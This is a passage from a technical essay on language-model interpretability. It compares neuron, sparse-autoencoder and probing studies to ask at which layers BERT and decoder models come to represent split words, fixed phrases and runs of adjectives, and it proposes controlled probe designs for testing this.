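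Neither label clearly fits a run of adjectives, either. "Zany, lively" and "dark and delicious" share no words, so they aren't a recurring phrase, and they needn't share a topic. A student could have labeled the pattern shallow for its grammar or semantic for its tone. The study can therefore show where topics overtake repeated words, but not where the mid-level patterns of the BERT study would fall between them.

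Geva and colleagues also ran an experiment without annotators. For 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer, they took the 50 prefixes that activated each one most strongly, deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured the relative change in activation. Deleting the last token had more effect than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers. This fits the annotators' labels, because deleting the last token can remove the word that triggers a neuron for "press" but removes little of the context that activates a neuron for television shows.

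The deletion test is ambiguous for a run of adjectives. Deleting the last word of "zany, lively, uninhibited" still leaves a run of two, but a decoder's activation would then be measured at the final comma, where a neuron that responds to adjective runs may be inactive. Replacing the last adjective with a noun would be safer here too, with the same replacement after a single adjective for comparison.

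Two other measurements change at about the same depth as the labels. The number of active neurons per example falls towards layer 10, and the values begin to predict the next word. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output embeddings to find its highest-scoring word, and compared this with the word that followed the neuron's strongest prefix. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess. The change in the upper layers may therefore be partly a shift towards prediction, not only towards more abstract patterns. BERT fills gaps instead of continuing a text, so it may not make this shift at the same depth or in the same way.

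### Words in several pieces

The simplest pattern over several tokens is a single word that the tokenizer has split. The tokenizer of Llama 2, Meta's family of decoders, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model has to recover the word from the combination, which researchers call *detokenization*. The pieces are adjacent and always come in the same order. If models represent short, fixed patterns first, they should represent this one in very early layers.

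Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied words split into several tokens in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They took 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. A simple classifier tried to tell words from nonwords by comparing the hidden state of each last token with its nearest neighbours. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, improved sharply between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89 per cent at layer 13. On the second-to-last token of longer words it reached only 61 per cent, so the classifier seems to rely on the word being complete, not merely on tokens that often occur together.

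To find out which word the model had recovered, they inserted the last token's hidden state into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word in 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of the words, it failed with hidden states from every layer. The model's output serves as the label, so nobody had to judge whether a pattern was present.

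Another readout gave a much later layer. Kaplan and colleagues split words that are normally one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the last piece's hidden state was closest to the original word's input embedding. The success rate peaked at over 80 per cent around layer 15. The two tests used different words, but the gap of about eight layers within one model is a reason not to treat any single peak as the layer where a word is assembled.

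Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more closely by intervening in the same model. They also split whole words artificially, which let them compare the last piece with the intact word near the end of the network. The split "po" + "or" worked well, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to "poor". The split "err" + "or" reached only 0.48 with "error". Since the last piece is the same in both, the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter collected 6,409 such pairs and copied the output of one component at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how much of the gap to the successful word this closed:

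$$g=\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}}-c_{\text{failed}}}$$

where each $c$ is the similarity to the successful word, here "poor".

Copying the attention output of the second layer (layer 1 in the paper, which counts from zero) closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than any other single component. Busigin and Pinter then used pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53 per cent. Attention thus carries information about the first piece to the last piece, and the feed-forward part combines the two.

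Words split into more pieces need more layers, but the increase is not proportional. Copying the whole hidden state closed 80 per cent of the gap by the third layer for words split into two pieces and by the seventh for words split into six. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. The pieces in between pass information along and partly make up for each other when one is disrupted.

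Attention in the second layer also carries information between whole words, but with a much weaker effect. Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention test on sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which contain no split words, and it closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same metric. The split-word result therefore does not show that the model recognises combinations of ordinary words at the second layer. Adjective sequences are such combinations, so the layer at which the model begins to represent them remains an open question.

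The method also requires a one-token version of each word as a reference, so it excludes rare words and names that are always split into several tokens, for which assembly matters most.

### Fixed phrases and the tokens inside them

Names and set phrases such as "Star Wars" and "break a leg" have meanings that their words don't predict, and a model could store them much as it stores a word split into several tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a sign of this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. The probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell quickly in the early layers at the last token of a split word or named entity, but not at other tokens.

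Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens. At each token of the sequence, they used the probes for the two tokens before it and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell between the second and the tenth layer (1 and 9 in their numbering). Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the sum of these falls for answers that belong to the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the sum for answers that lie before it. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the fall when a probe has to recover the last token from its own hidden state. The score is

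$$\psi=\frac{D_{\text{last}}+D_{\text{in}}-D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

A sequence scores high if its last token loses information about the tokens inside the sequence but not about those outside. Llama splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The full word should score higher than "g" + "ary" alone, because "Cal" is outside the shorter sequence and losing information about it would lower that sequence's score.

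The score is a poor detector of both split words and names. On Wikipedia text, 44.9 per cent of the sequences it picked out in Llama-2-7b were split words or named entities, but it found fewer than 2 per cent of the split words in the text. In Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times larger, only 5 per cent of the sequences it picked out were in either group. Some of the others were longer expressions, including "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". Feucht and colleagues used spaces to identify words and a standard program to identify names, so these expressions counted as errors even though the model may treat them as units. The average drop in the probes' accuracy, which occurs for both split words and names, is better evidence of early processing.

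Neurons for particular phrases are also common in the lower layers of decoders, but they seldom respond to one phrase alone. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that use at most $k$ neurons to detect a feature, so a good result with $k=1$ points to a single neuron that responds to the feature. They took the labels from text in which the feature was already known, such as code in a given programming language or sentences with marked parts of speech.

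They found that combinations of neurons in the early layers represented compound words such as "social security", and that each of these neurons was also active on many unrelated phrases. Neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature were more common in the middle layers and for broader contexts, such as whether the text is Python code. They inferred from the models' weights that features share neurons much more in the first quarter of the feed-forward layers than in the rest.

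When many phrases share a neuron, a phrase can seem to appear in a later layer than it does. Suppose several early neurons each respond about equally to 50 phrases, and "social security" is the only phrase they have in common. It would make up about 2 per cent of each neuron's strongest contexts, although the neurons together identify it perfectly. In a higher layer, it might make up 95 per cent of the strongest contexts of a dedicated neuron. A count based on single neurons would then place the phrase's onset in the higher layer. A dictionary reduces this error if it contains a direction for the phrase. This is one reason not to combine Geva and colleagues' neurons and Yun and colleagues' factors into one curve.

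A detector's layer can be misleading even for a single token. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined the OPT models, decoders with 125 million to 66 billion parameters whose neurons are exactly zero when inactive. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it responded to one to five tokens, was active at least 95 per cent of the time when one of them occurred, and had at least 95 per cent of its activations on them. By this rule, which needs no human judgement, the largest model had 5,351 token detectors.

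Different layers had detectors for different tokens. In the largest model, no layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together covered over 10,000. That model had a detector for "title" in layer 1, one for "weather" in layer 5 and one for "school" in layer 10. The input already identifies the token "school", so detecting it doesn't require ten layers of processing. Voita and colleagues report that different layers also detect different sequences of two and three tokens. They looked for these detectors mainly in the lower half of each model, so their finding doesn't show how many occur in the upper half.

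A neuron's layer is therefore weak evidence of how much processing its pattern needs. A neuron that detects runs of adjectives might be at layer 8 because the runs first become detectable there, or because training happened to put it there. Yun and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following one direction through all the layers.

More than 80 per cent of the token detectors also write a vector that points away from the tokens they detect. They seem to remove information about the current word while promoting likely next words. Such removal could also raise a top-activation share. If a direction responded both to single words of praise and to runs of adjectives, and later layers removed only the signal from single words, runs would fill the top of the ranking even though the model detected them no better than before. Plotting the two averages behind the run effect separately would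 show whether the share rises because the response to runs grows or because the response to single adjectives shrinks.

### Surveys of sparse autoencoder features

With an SAE at every layer, researchers can examine what kinds of feature each layer contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer decoder, using SAEs with 131,072 features per layer. They selected 540 of the about two million features that were active mostly in one of 15 languages. GPT-4.1 described each selected feature from 40 of its strongest examples. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature was active in other examples, with a median accuracy of about 75 per cent (chance was 50).

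Andrylie and colleagues interpreted the descriptions of English features as a hierarchy. Features in the first and third layers concerned punctuation, function words, parts of words and common short phrases. Those in the fifth and ninth layers concerned longer phrases and clauses that express an action, state or relationship. Those in the last layer concerned list structure, the difference between formal and conversational style, and the flow of dialogue. They interpreted the other languages in a broadly similar way, with exceptions such as a Russian feature for named entities that appeared earlier than the features around it would suggest.

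This is the closest match to the order in BERT, and it comes from a newer model, a different kind of unit and a machine annotator. But it is a verbal summary, not a count. Andrylie and colleagues say that many lower-layer features persist in higher layers and that they focused on what was distinctive in the deeper layers. Such a summary will suggest a hierarchy even if most features in the last layer resemble those in the first.

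According to GPT-4.1's description, one of the English features in the last layer marks "structural elements in formal or factual writing", including numbers, dates, conjunctions, prepositions, punctuation and proper nouns. Several of these also appear in the summary of the lowest layers. The feature may respond to formal style, or just to the commas and function words that are frequent in formal text. Testing which is correct would require controlled sentences like those proposed for the adjective factor.

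The selection also excluded the patterns of most interest here. A feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of the tokens in at least one language and in at least 98 per cent of that language's examples. A specific detector for adjective runs would be active far less often, so its absence from the survey is not evidence that the SAEs lack one.

A smaller study, which fixed its labels in advance, found more topical features in higher layers. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained an eight-layer decoder on 37 late eighteenth- and nineteenth-century novels by women, and trained an SAE on each layer. They wrote 665 short prompts, labelled them with eleven themes such as marriage, class and duty, and counted the features that responded selectively to a theme. The count rose from 4 in layer 1 to 147 in layer 7 and was 142 in layer 8.

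Some of this rise is an artefact of the method. The SAEs for the upper layers had 4,480 features and those for the lowest two had 2,688, so there were more features to find in the upper layers, but this can't explain a 37-fold increase. A more serious problem is that the activation cut-off for counting a feature was 5.0 at every layer. The SAEs for layers 2 and 8 recovered the direction of the hidden states about equally well, but the squared error was eight times larger at layer 8. The hidden states at layer 8 are therefore probably two to three times as long, which makes a fixed cut-off easier to pass. A cut-off relative to each layer's typical activation would give a fairer count.

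In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many features go beyond surface patterns, but only at one layer. They drew 1,000 features at random from an SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In a blinded test, a feature counted as high-level if at least six of ten strong contexts, each from a different document, shared a concept or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, could account for. Only 17.2 per cent of the features passed. The other 82.8 per cent can't all be called shallow, because they include features without any clear pattern as well as those with a surface pattern.

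Wang and colleagues then trained an SAE on averages over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens from the same layer of the same model, and the share of high-level features rose to 34.8 per cent. Chance accounts for only two or three points in either direction with samples of this size, so the difference comes from how they built the dictionary. Since a different SAE can make the same layer seem twice as conceptual, a comparison between layers is only meaningful when the dictionaries have the same design, size and training data. Averaging over long stretches would also be a poor choice for studying adjective runs, since three adjectives contribute little to an average over 128 tokens.

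### Comparing depths across models

To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often divide the layer number $\ell$ by the total $L$, as the next table does for the main changes. The first block of every model is layer 1, except in the Llama2-7B figures for repeated words, which use Kaplan and colleagues' layer numbers.

| Model | Change | Source of the labels | Layers | Relative depth |
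|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B | Split word close to the intact word | Similarity of hidden states | 3–7 of 32 | 9–22% |
| Llama2-7B | Model can repeat a split word | The model's own output | 5–7 of 32 | 16–22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English features for phrases and clauses | GPT-4.1 | 5 and 9 of 16 | 31% and 56% |
| BERT | Lists of adjectives become reliable | Reading by Yun and colleagues | 4–8 of 12 | 33–67% |
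| WikiText-103 decoder | Topics overtake repeated words | Graduate students | 9–10 of 16 | 56–63% |
| Eight-layer decoder | Most features for social themes | Annotated prompts | 7 of 8 | 88% |

It is plausible that assembling a word comes first, then phrases and lists, then topics, and it is encouraging that people, a language model and automatic measures all contribute to this order. But the rows describe different events. The BERT row covers the gradual growth of one pattern, the WikiText row marks the point where one class of patterns outnumbers another, and the last row gives the peak of a count. Adjective lists in BERT and topics in the 16-layer decoder both change at around 60 per cent of the depth, but this doesn't mean that the two models do the same thing there.

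Dividing by $L$ also assumes that a process takes up more layers in proportion to the model's depth, which doesn't seem to be true of word assembly. Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiment on twelve decoders from eight families and found that the depth varied with how a model encodes word order. Models with *rotary* encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, closed 80 per cent of the gap within 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position needed 5 to 10. Neither the number of layers nor the number of parameters separated the two groups. A process that takes three layers whatever the model's size takes up 25 per cent of the depth in a 12-layer model and less than 4 per cent in an 80-layer one.

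BERT learns a vector for each position, which may be one reason its multi-word patterns appear as late as they do. A model with rotary encoding might detect a run of adjectives at a much smaller relative depth. Busigin and Pinter tested only decoders and only split words, and they describe their explanation for the difference as untested. The idea is still easy to check. If it is right, all patterns that depend on neighbouring words should shift, and topics should shift less.

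Comparing the order in which patterns appear would avoid the need for relative depth. In BERT, runs of nouns pass a 50 per cent share by layer 6, unit conversions by layer 8 and institutions with their abbreviations by layer 10. A researcher could choose one feature for each pattern in another model, apply the same written rules and check whether the patterns appear in the same order. Three patterns would match by chance one time in six. Adding runs of adjectives and one more pattern would make the test much stronger, because five patterns that first appear at different layers would match by chance one time in 120.

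Llama 3.2 1B would be a practical choice because SAEs are available for all its layers. These SAEs were trained on the feed-forward outputs, so their features show what each layer adds, not what the hidden state already contains. To compare the results with BERT, the researcher would need SAEs trained on the hidden states and would have to measure activations at the last word of each pattern, the first position at which a decoder has processed the whole pattern.

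## Comparing the result with probes for grammatical structure

Yun and colleagues started with a direction and read the contexts where it was strongest to find out what it represented. A researcher who uses a probe starts with labels instead, such as "this word belongs to a run of adjectives", and trains a small classifier to predict them from the hidden states of one layer. Repeating this at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. The best-known result of this kind, that BERT handles grammar in roughly the order of a textbook pipeline, was published two years before the adjective factor and has had serious critics.

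### Why a probe and a count can give different layers

The simplest probe estimates the probability that a word has the label as

$$p(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $w$, with one weight for each of the 768 numbers in the hidden state $h$. Each layer has its own probe, so a pattern that changes direction between layers doesn't cause the problem it would with a shared dictionary.

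Because the labels guide the training, a probe can also add up cues that are too weak to notice one at a time. Suppose that at layer 3 each of 64 dimensions is higher for words in adjective runs by half a standard deviation, with independent, normally distributed noise. If $d_k$ is the difference on dimension $k$ in standard deviations, the best possible accuracy on a balanced sample is

$$\Phi\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k d_k^2}\right)$$

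where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One dimension alone gives $\Phi(0.25)$, or 60 per cent, and all 64 together give $\Phi(2)$, or 98 per cent. A top-activation count on one of these dimensions would find almost nothing. If one word in a hundred belongs to a run, runs make up only about 4 per cent of the values that lie more than three standard deviations above the average for other words.

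Sparse coding would not necessarily recover the combined direction either, since it selects directions that reconstruct all hidden states well, and adjective runs are rare. A probe therefore tends to place a pattern at the same layer as a count of the strongest activations, or at an earlier one. Its accuracy also covers the instances that the count ignores. But the probe will use anything that correlates with the label, such as commas or words of praise, so its success doesn't mean that the layer has a unit for adjective runs.

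### The pipeline result of 2019

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) froze BERT's weights and trained probes for eight tasks. In "The critic called the show zany", part-of-speech tagging marks "zany" as an adjective, constituent labelling marks "the show" as a noun phrase, and dependency labelling marks "critic" as the subject of "called". Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, and coreference determines whether two expressions, such as "the show" and a later "it", refer to the same thing. The other three tasks cover named entity types, finer properties of the participants in an event, and relations between pairs of nouns. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so it could use information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT had already encoded it in those vectors.

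A probe on a single layer can miss information that is spread over several, so Tenney and colleagues let each probe read a weighted mixture of layers:

$$m=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\beta_\ell\,h^{(\ell)},\qquad \sum_\ell\beta_\ell=1$$

The probe learns the positive weights $\beta_\ell$ and the scale $\gamma$ during training. The *centre of gravity* is the average layer under these weights:

$$C=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\,\beta_\ell$$

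Their other measure comes from a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $F_\ell$ is the F1 score of the probe that can use layers 0 to $\ell$, the gain from layer $\ell$ is $\Delta_\ell=F_\ell-F_{\ell-1}$, and the *expected layer* is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\ell}$$

It approximates the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, leaving out examples that the probe gets right at layer 0 or never gets right.

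Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT showed much the same order as the 24-layer version, with each task at a similar relative depth. The order is an average, and individual sentences could differ from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked.

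At layer 0, 89 per cent of the part-of-speech tags in the development data were already correct, so the expected layer for part-of-speech tagging describes at most the remaining 11 per cent. Before the first layer, BERT therefore usually has one piece of information needed to recognise a run of adjectives, which is that a word like "lively" is an adjective.

### One task, several depths

The two measures match much less closely on depth than on order. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. According to Tenney and colleagues, the gains come early because many examples can be guessed from shallow statistics and only the hard ones need more layers. The largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that improved the score.

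An invented task in a six-layer model shows how far apart the answers can be.

| Layer | F1 with all layers up to this one | Gain | Weight in the full probe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60 | – | 0.05 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 88 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 91 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 93 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 94 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 94 | 0 | 0.20 |

The expected layer is $(20+16+9+8+5)/34\approx1.7$, the centre of gravity is 4.2, and the score first passes 90 at layer 3. All three correctly describe the same probes. The expected layer is where the typical solvable example becomes solvable, while the centre of gravity is where the full probe gets its most useful input. This can be several layers later because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers wrote.

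The expected layer also depends on the test set. If the F1 scores are treated as percentages of examples solved, dropping the examples that become solvable at layer 1 leaves gains of 8, 3, 2 and 1. The expected layer then rises to 2.7, although the model is unchanged. A corpus with many easy adjective lists could make the pattern look early for this reason alone.

### Does the order survive a statistical test?

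*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tests the pipeline claim statistically rather than by inspecting charts. It also re-examines a study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), who trained probes on single layers of the 12-layer BERT for ten tasks and concluded that the bottom layers represent surface information, the middle layers syntax and the top layers meaning.

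Jawahar and colleagues' own scores give little support to the idea that semantic information peaks in higher layers than syntactic information. The two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, peak at layers 3 and 4. The three syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic tasks at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Niu and colleagues measured how well the peak layers follow the pipeline order (surface, syntactic, semantic) with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface tasks. Many of the peaks are also nearly flat. For example, the tense probe's scores at layers 6 and 11 differ by at most 0.3 percentage points.

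For Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, the correlation with the pipeline order depends on the measure. It was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which with eight tasks is compatible with chance ($p=0.44$). The first figure may not be strong evidence for the pipeline, because Niu and colleagues found a similarly strong correlation (−0.869) between the pipeline order and how unevenly a task's gains are distributed over the layers. The largest gain came in the first four layers in every task, and in the first layer in six of the eight.

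These two correlations are hard to separate because spreading out the gains raises the expected layer by itself. A task that improves by the same amount at each of 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, even though no particular stage of the model handles it. Coreference may therefore have a later expected layer than part-of-speech tagging because its gains continue further into the later layers, not because BERT begins it later. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit a parallel arrangement equally well, with surface, syntactic and semantic information present together throughout the layers.

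They also object that averaging layer numbers is a fallacy because the numbers are ordinal. This seems too strong, since each number does count blocks of computation, but the blocks may not all do the same amount of work. Suppose one task makes half its gains at layer 1 and half at layer 11, while another makes all its gains at layer 5. The first task has the later expected layer, 6 against 5, but the earlier median layer, where half the total gain has arrived, 1 against 5. The median stays the same even if some blocks do more work than others, so it is worth reporting next to the expected layer.

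Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, which learns attention weights over both words and layers and can set them differently for each sentence. They trained it on Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training for each. GridLoc again relied on lower layers for the surface tasks, but the agreement with the pipeline fell from 0.503 to 0.134 when they counted only the syntactic and semantic tasks. The most heavily weighted layer varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for tense and 0.6 for the depth of the grammatical tree.

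GridLoc also has weaknesses. Its designers acknowledge that reading attention weights as a measure of importance is controversial, and the 600 results per task include probes from early in training, before the weights had settled. But the overlap in Jawahar and colleagues' peak layers doesn't depend on GridLoc, and it is enough to make "syntax in the middle, meaning at the top" a poor basis for predicting where a multi-word pattern should appear.

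### Adjectives that become harder to identify

The probes discussed so far give one curve per task, which can hide differences between words. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) examined results within a single task. The study probed BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and multilingual BERT on six Dutch datasets covering parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. Both models roughly followed the pipeline order, and the mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9.

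To study parts of speech more closely, de Vries and colleagues trained a separate probe on the input embeddings and on each of the 12 layers of both models, 26 in all. For 85 per cent of the test words, all 26 probes gave the correct label, so the analysis covered the remaining 1,720 words, which at least one probe got wrong. On these, scores for closed classes such as determiners and pronouns rose until about layer 6 and then mostly held steady. Scores for verbs kept improving over more layers than scores for nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives much more often in the second half of the models than in the first. The BERTje probes labelled the adjective "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) correctly in the lowest layers, as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and correctly again in higher layers.

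If the English BERT behaves similarly, it may become harder to identify a word as an adjective in some of the layers where the adjective factor grows more reliable. These trends would be compatible, because keeping each word's grammatical class easy to read may be less useful once the model has represented a list of descriptions. A curve for adjectives as a part of speech therefore can't stand in for a curve for adjective runs, since the two may move in opposite directions.

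### From word classes to whole sentences

A run is a relation between words, so probes for sentence structure are closer to it than probes for word classes. A *structural probe* learns one matrix $B$ for a layer so that

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

approximates the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the sentence's dependency tree. Joining the words at the smallest total distance then gives a predicted tree, and the score is the percentage of correct links.

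*Derivational Probing* (2025) uses a version of this probe and the expected layer to compare small phrases, such as the words inside a subject, with the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In both sizes of BERT, the phrases had the lower expected layer in all four sentence types. In GPT-2, a decoder, the two expected layers were close together. The BERT result fits the idea that local structure comes first, but a higher expected layer can mean either that the model begins to represent a structure later or that the representation improves more gradually. The result is also of little use for adjective lists, because the study excluded sentences with any punctuation before the final mark, which removed every list with a comma. Stacked adjectives could remain in the data, but the study gives no separate score for them.

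Structural probes are sensitive to the distance between words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on layer 16 of two 32-layer decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and of the 24-layer BERT. They tested the probes on sentences that varied one property at a time. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 0.4 once they were three words apart. A single noun in between often made the probe link the verb to the wrong noun. The predictability of the words had little effect.

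This bias could make measurements of adjective runs too low or too high. In "a big red ball" both adjectives depend on "ball", but a probe that favours neighbours may link "big" to "red". In a longer run the first adjective is farther from the noun, so accuracy would fall with length even if the model represented long runs well. A probe could also link adjectives in a list only because they are close together. Diego-Simón and colleagues used a single layer, so their results don't show whether the bias changes with depth, though it may well.

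In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that syntax probes usually score best in the middle layers. Models with better probe scores did not prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones more reliably on the full benchmark, for any of three kinds of probe. Scores from the structural probe explained about 5 per cent of the variation between models in this preference, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.117$).

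*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared probes and behaviour on the same sentences, testing whether seven decoder models register who is to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave". With Qwen3-14B Instruct, the probe was right on every item, while the model chose the correct paraphrase for only 14 of the 24 items of this type. The probe's score is the best over all layers and several combinations of words, which inflates it on a benchmark of 48 items. Still, the gap is another sign that the layer where a probe does best need not be the layer where the model uses the information.

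In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared layers without training a classifier. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They measured how well each set of sentences preserved the nearest neighbours of the other, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated. In DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter decoder, the similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when they kept the last six tokens in order. For paraphrases, which share a meaning but not a structure, similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones.

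In this result, meaning becomes prominent in later layers than grammatical form, as Tenney and colleagues' order suggests, but form remains prominent in almost every layer, which is closer to Niu and colleagues' parallel stripes. The high similarity in the lowest layers probably comes largely from single words, because the parts of speech match position by position and a word's class can usually be identified from its own vector. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that those layers represent combinations of words.

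### Reversing the probe

A probe for adjectives may succeed just because the hidden state identifies the word, and most words belong to one class. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an *encoding probe*, which predicts the hidden state from known properties of the word instead of the other way round. They fit a linear regression on all the properties together and measure the share of variance that it fails to explain:

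$$U=\frac{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is the predicted hidden state of token $i$ and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Leaving out one group of properties and refitting raises $U$, and the rise measures what that group contributes beyond the others.

The text models were BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, all encoders, so the method still needs testing on decoders. The lexical properties were a static vector for each word, and the syntactic ones included part of speech, dependency type and depth in the tree. Leaving out either group made the predictions worse in BERT, and leaving out the lexical group had the larger effect. BERT's hidden states therefore contain grammatical information that the identity of the word doesn't account for. The sizes of the two contributions are harder to compare, because a group with more dimensions can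 explain more. In a speech model, cutting the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57 per cent of its original size.

To apply this to adjective runs, a researcher could add a property that is 1 for words in a run and 0 otherwise, and find the layer at which leaving it out begins to matter. Runs are rare, however, so the property may account for little of the variance. Suppose membership in a run shifts the hidden state by a vector whose squared length equals the variance within each group. The property then accounts for only about 1 per cent of the total variance if 1 per cent of the tokens are in runs, but 20 per cent if half of them are. The sample should therefore contain many runs, and the proportion of tokens in runs should be the same at every layer.

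### What a probe for adjective sequences would need

Being in a run of adjectives has to be the only reliable difference between the two classes. If the negative examples were random words, the probe could succeed by recognising adjectives, which it can mostly do at layer 0. A better dataset includes the same adjective both inside and outside a run.

| Sentence | Label for "lively" | Shortcut that the example blocks |
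|---|---|---|
| The show was zany, lively and uninhibited. | Run | – |
| The show was lively. | No run | Recognising the word |
| The show, lively throughout, ran for a year. | No run | Looking for commas |
| The lively show had a zany host and an uninhibited crowd. | No run | Counting nearby adjectives |
| The show had dancers, a lively band and jugglers. | No run | Looking for any list |

The probe should receive the hidden state of only one word. If it received the whole phrase "zany, lively and uninhibited", as Tenney and colleagues' probes for longer phrases did, it could count the adjectives itself, even at layer 0. When the probe receives one word, and words and positions are balanced between the labels, accuracy at layer 0 should be 50 per cent. A higher figure means that the vocabulary or the position in the sentence still predicts the label.

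Adjectives in the test set should not appear in the training set, so that the probe can't benefit from memorising words. Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, like those of Acevedo and colleagues, conveniently provide new words in the same construction. Agarwal and colleagues also subtracted each word's layer 0 vector from its hidden state before training, to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. In BERT, this removes the layer 0 contribution only roughly, because the model repeatedly normalises its hidden states. Agarwal and colleagues' control probe, which has to recover how similar two words of the same class are in a static word list, tests whether some layers are easier to extract information from than others. If the control peaks at the same layer as the adjective probe, the peak may be unrelated to runs of adjectives.

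Lists and stacked adjectives need separate labels, and so do runs of different lengths. In a decoder, the label can only apply from the second adjective onwards. It also makes sense to train each probe with several seeds, to use different sentences for choosing the best layer and for calculating its final score, and to publish the scores for every layer.

A researcher could then use the same labelled words to compare the probes with the adjective factor. Each could be scored by the probability that it ranks a random word from a run above a random word outside one, which is 0.5 by chance and requires no cut-off. The researcher could plot this score across layers for a new probe trained at each layer, for the layer 8 probe applied unchanged to every layer, and for the activation of factor 35. If the new probes did well at layer 3 and the factor only at layer 7, the information would be available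 before the factor tracks it. If the layer 8 probe also failed at layer 3, the early information would lie along a different direction from the one that probe uses. If all three curves rose between the same two layers, that would be much stronger evidence that BERT first combines the adjectives there.

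## Testing whether later layers build on earlier ones

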